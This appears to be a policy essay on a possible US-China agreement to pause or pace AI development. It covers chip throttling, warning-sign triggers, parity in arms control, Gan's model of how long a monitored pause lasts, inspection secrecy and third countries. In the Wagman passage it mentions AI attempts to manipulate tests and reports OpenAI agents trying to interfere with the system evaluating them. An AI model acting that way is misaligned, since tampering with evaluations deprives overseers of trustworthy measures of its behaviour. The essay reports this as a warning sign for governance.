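Trump has shown no interest in slowing AI development. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI.

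China's government sounds more cooperative but has not proposed a pause either. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and is willing to keep talking with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. A government could accept that principle and still train larger models every year. Negotiating through the United Nations would also bring in many more parties. If the talks required consensus, any of them could block an agreement, as India did in Geneva in 1996.

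Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions human control of AI in general but not this military promise. The two countries had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

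Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Throttling, warning signs and parity

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" and to give it up in exchange for a mutual agreement on pacing. China's supply of advanced chips would be an obvious target. Kennedy had no comparable leverage over the Soviet weapons programme, so an American president may have more to bargain with today.

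The leverage that the United States has over China through chip exports may be shrinking. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that Washington lets them buy, because China is trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind, so a threat to its chip supply could still be effective for some time.

Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks the two countries can reach an agreement without trusting each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, advises them to agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development would slow or stop when those signs appeared, rather than negotiate how fast AI should advance. Her examples of warning signs include rapid growth in research AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts to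 manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in the use of compute. Inspectors could miss some breaches as long as they made the risks and drawbacks of cheating outweigh the benefits.

An agreement that takes effect only when a warning sign appears is easier to sign than a permanent speed limit, since neither side gives anything up until then. But some of the signs have already appeared, including one Wagman herself cites, in which OpenAI agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Negotiators would still have to agree on a threshold for each sign, and a government that was ahead would have a strong incentive to set it high. Most of the signs also appear inside a company's research programme, which is much harder for a rival to observe than the number of data centres.

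A more basic doubt is that arms control succeeds only between equals. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, notes that the START treaties capped American and Russian warheads at identical levels. He argues that every bilateral agreement on strategic arms came either at parity or after one side decided it couldn't win and should lock in a disadvantage. He cites estimates of a 6-to-12-month US lead in AI and writes that American policymakers want to extend it by up to two years before negotiating.

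The 1963 treaty does not fit this rule well. The American Joint Chiefs believed they had nuclear superiority, and Khrushchev later admitted how weak his position had been, yet both countries signed. Mahmood can answer that the treaty did not require the Americans to give up their lead. His rule is also fairly loose, because any unequal agreement can be described as one in which the weaker side accepted its disadvantage.

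### How a follower catches up with a paused leader

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examined how long two countries could sustain a pause that benefited both. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, was testing agreements such as Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. His model has one leader and one follower, and these variables:

- F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The scale runs from 0, for a model that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, for a model that surpasses human scientists in every field.
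- K is the leader's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share of it that the leader uses for research on capabilities.
- φ is the productivity of research, which depends on the capability of the models that help with it. It rises tenfold between 0 and 1.
- a is the initial speed of the follower's own research, measured at capability 0, and γ is the rate at which its research capacity grows.
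- δ is the share of the gap between the two countries that diffusion closes each month.

If t is the number of months since the start, the two countries advance each month by:

Leader: φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

Follower: a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The exponent of 0.5 means that four times as much compute only doubles the speed of research. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every 12 months.

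At the start, the leader is at 0 and the follower, six months behind, is at −0.058. Each month, the follower's own research adds about 0.0014, and diffusion adds another 0.0062 by closing 10.6 per cent of the gap. Diffusion therefore provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

Suppose that the leader then stops. If the follower's own research stayed at a constant speed a, it would close a gap of G in:

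T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Diffusion adds less each month as the gap shrinks, so the follower must close the rest of it mainly through its own research. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. That figure is an assumption, because Gan chose a and δ to match judgements by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote Plan A.

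The leader can pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead. In Gan's scenario, the probability of a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research, and to 27 per cent if both countries do so. The follower is hardly a necessary party to a pause that short, but it becomes one for longer pauses, since a 36-month pause by both countries lowers the risk to 2.3 per cent.

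These low figures depend on the generous assumption that the first country to reach capability 1 ends the danger from both countries' models. If the follower's models stay dangerous until it also reaches capability 1, the risk is 94 per cent after the leader's 12-month pause and 79 per cent after a mutual pause of 24 months.

### An agreement that lasts 18.9 months

Gan then asked when both countries would accept and keep an agreement. Each of them can pause or secretly advance, with four possible payoffs:

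| Payoff | Situation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | It advances while the other waits | 3.2 |
| C | Both pause | 2.5 |
| R | Both race | 1.0 |
| S | It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

He built these values from a country's chance of surviving, the value of survival (1), the value of controlling powerful AI (4) and the cost of development (0.8) or of waiting (0.2). The assumed risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. If both pause, for example, each expects half the value of control, so C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The payoffs have the same order as in the companies' dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race.

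Monitoring produces m findings a month on average if someone cheats, and it costs each country 27m. A country that discovers cheating within its response window, w, can restart its own programme in time and turn the breakout into an ordinary race. Cooperation is then possible under three conditions:

1. Cheating must not pay. The chance of catching a cheat within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), so m has to be at least ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]. In the example ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.
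2. Monitoring must be worth its cost to both countries. Each will pay for at most (C − R)/27 findings a month, which is 1.5/27, or 0.0556.
3. The threat to restart must be credible, which requires R to be greater than S.

Together, the conditions on cheating and cost require a window of at least 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556). If the leader can restart immediately, its window is the time the follower needs to catch up. That time is 12 months when the pause begins, so the agreement can start, but it falls to 6.89 months after 18.9 months of pause. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

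This example requires little monitoring. At the start, m only has to be 0.032, which gives a cheat a 32 per cent chance of getting caught in time. A secret advance would still succeed about two times in three, but a country that gets caught loses so much that cheating would do it more harm than good on average. A government that wanted real protection against a breakout, not just a rival with no incentive to try one, would need far more monitoring.

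### Why growing compute shortens the time to respond

During the pause, both countries keep their capabilities fixed, so the gap between them does not change, but their stocks of chips continue to grow. If the country that is behind starts cheating in the second year, it has the same gap to close as it would have had on the first day, but much more compute.

| Months into the pause | Speed of the follower's own research, relative to the start | Time to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) |
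|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 2 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 4 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

Detection after ten months would be soon enough at the beginning but too late a year later. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. An agreement could therefore last longer if it limited the growth of compute as well as its use. MIRI's draft would allow this, since its Council could cap world production of AI chips.

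Cooperation would last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, and could never begin if it cost twice as much. A two-month delay between a finding and the restart would shorten the agreement to 10.9 months. If the follower had to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors could verify it, cooperation would last 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides.

A credible threat to throttle China if it raced would also help in this model. If the threat lowered China's racing payoff from 1.0 to 0.7 and left the American payoff unchanged, China would have more to lose from getting caught. The required window would then fall to about 5.9 months, and the agreement would last about 23 months.

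Gan's results complicate the idea that arms control requires equal parties, because equality may make an agreement easier to accept but harder to keep. A follower that matched the leader's compute but was six months behind in capability would catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could not start at the assumed cost of monitoring. A wider lead gives the leader more time to respond, which seems to favour the American hawks. But if the leader also expected to win 55 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less by cooperating, and the agreement would last only 10.8 months.

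The figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast, because Gan chose his values for survival and control without evidence. He also assumed that briefly overtaking a paused rival brings a real strategic advantage, although in his simulation the leader still reaches capability 1 before a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause. When he replaced the assumed risks with the much higher ones from his scenario, cooperation was possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating. Racing together also remains a stable outcome at every date, so the model can show when two countries could cooperate but not that they would.

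### A third country in the model

Gan models two countries, each with a single programme that its government controls. A third country that had the same resources as the follower in his model and stayed outside the agreement would reach the paused frontier in 12 months, however well the two members monitored each other. Their agreement would then lose much of its purpose before the 18.9 months were over. No country outside the two is that close today. If the next closest actor is a couple of years away, as MIRI estimates, the two members' suspicion of each other would be the more urgent problem.

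Independent developers would threaten the agreement sooner. In Gan's model, a country cheats only if its government decides to, and there are no false alarms. In reality, a company might break the rules without its government's knowledge, and the other side could mistake this for a national breakout and resume racing. More developers also mean more sites to inspect. Doubling the cost of monitoring prevents any agreement in the model, so the number of companies could matter even in a treaty with two parties.

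Open-weight releases fit the model poorly. It assumes that diffusion from the leader to a single follower closes about a tenth of the gap between them each month, but someone who downloads a frontier AI system's weights closes the whole gap at once.

### Inspections that reveal secrets

The monitoring cost in Gan's example covers resources such as inspectors and equipment, but not the secrets a country gives away by letting inspectors in. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made this problem central to their explanation of why arms control is so rare. Each state needs to see enough to know whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. Two governments may both prefer a limit to a race and still fail to agree, because any inspection good enough to reassure one would endanger the other.

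The theory fits the dispute of 1963, when two governments that both said they wanted a comprehensive ban could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

Daley applied the theory to an agreement weaker than a pause. The United States and China could keep training, but they would declare every training run above a certain amount of compute in advance, and a joint body would check chip records and ask for access when something looked wrong. Daley thought this plausible if both wanted to avoid surprises and neither expected a small lead to become permanent, since a country that expected to keep its lead permanently would have no reason to take part.

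He argued that even this modest bargain faces problems that reinforce one another. More access gives more assurance of compliance but exposes more secrets, while limiting access leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand stricter inspection. Better technology may not resolve this, because an AI system good at spotting a hidden training run in a data centre's records would also be good at working out what else the data centre does.

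Under Gan's equations, an agreement can begin only if each unit of monitoring costs less than 47, and he assumed a cost of 27. If the secrets exposed by each unit were worth another 20 to either country, about three-quarters of the cost of the monitoring itself, there would be no agreement. Inspectors might also learn how the leader trains its models and take that knowledge home. Diffusion would then speed up, so the follower could catch up sooner and the leader would want still more inspections.

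Daley includes among the possible tools chips that could prove how their owners had used them without revealing the details of the training. Such chips would ease the conflict, but both governments would have to trust them. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so Beijing might suspect a hidden way to spy on China or shut the chips down.

Daley's argument is strongest for rules about what developers do inside a data centre, such as a ban on certain methods or a limit on post-training. It is weaker for a ban on very large training runs, because outsiders can see big data centres and their power supplies. Negotiators could start with the largest data centres, though training might then continue in the smaller clusters left out, as nuclear testing continued underground after 1963.

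### The other countries that a two-party agreement would need

Daley kept his example to two countries for simplicity, and noted that a real agreement would depend on other states that host chips, cloud services or parts of a training run. Those states fall into several groups:

- Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, which supply chips, memory or chip-making machines, would have to report their sales and refuse to supply holdouts.
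- Malaysia, where Chinese companies have rented computing power, and the United Arab Emirates, where American companies are helping to build a very large data-centre campus, would have to admit inspectors or require cloud companies to identify their customers. Otherwise either superpower could move a forbidden training run abroad.
- Russia and France have developers of their own and nuclear weapons, so other countries could not safely force them to comply. Mahmood puts Russia as much as four years behind the two leaders, which gives an agreement some time before it would need Moscow.

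The American restrictions of November suggest that Washington can regulate some of the chips in foreign data centres without a treaty, because American companies designed them. Beijing has no similar power over the companies that run American models abroad. To check what an American developer was doing in Abu Dhabi, it would need consent from both the Emirati and American governments.

Taiwan is the most awkward case because Beijing claims the island and would not accept its government as an equal party to a treaty. Xi warned Trump about Taiwan at the same meeting in Shenzhen where he called for cooperation on AI. The 1963 treaty offers a precedent for such disputes. Governments could sign it in Moscow, Washington or London. East Germany signed in Moscow, so the United States did not have to recognise it as a state.
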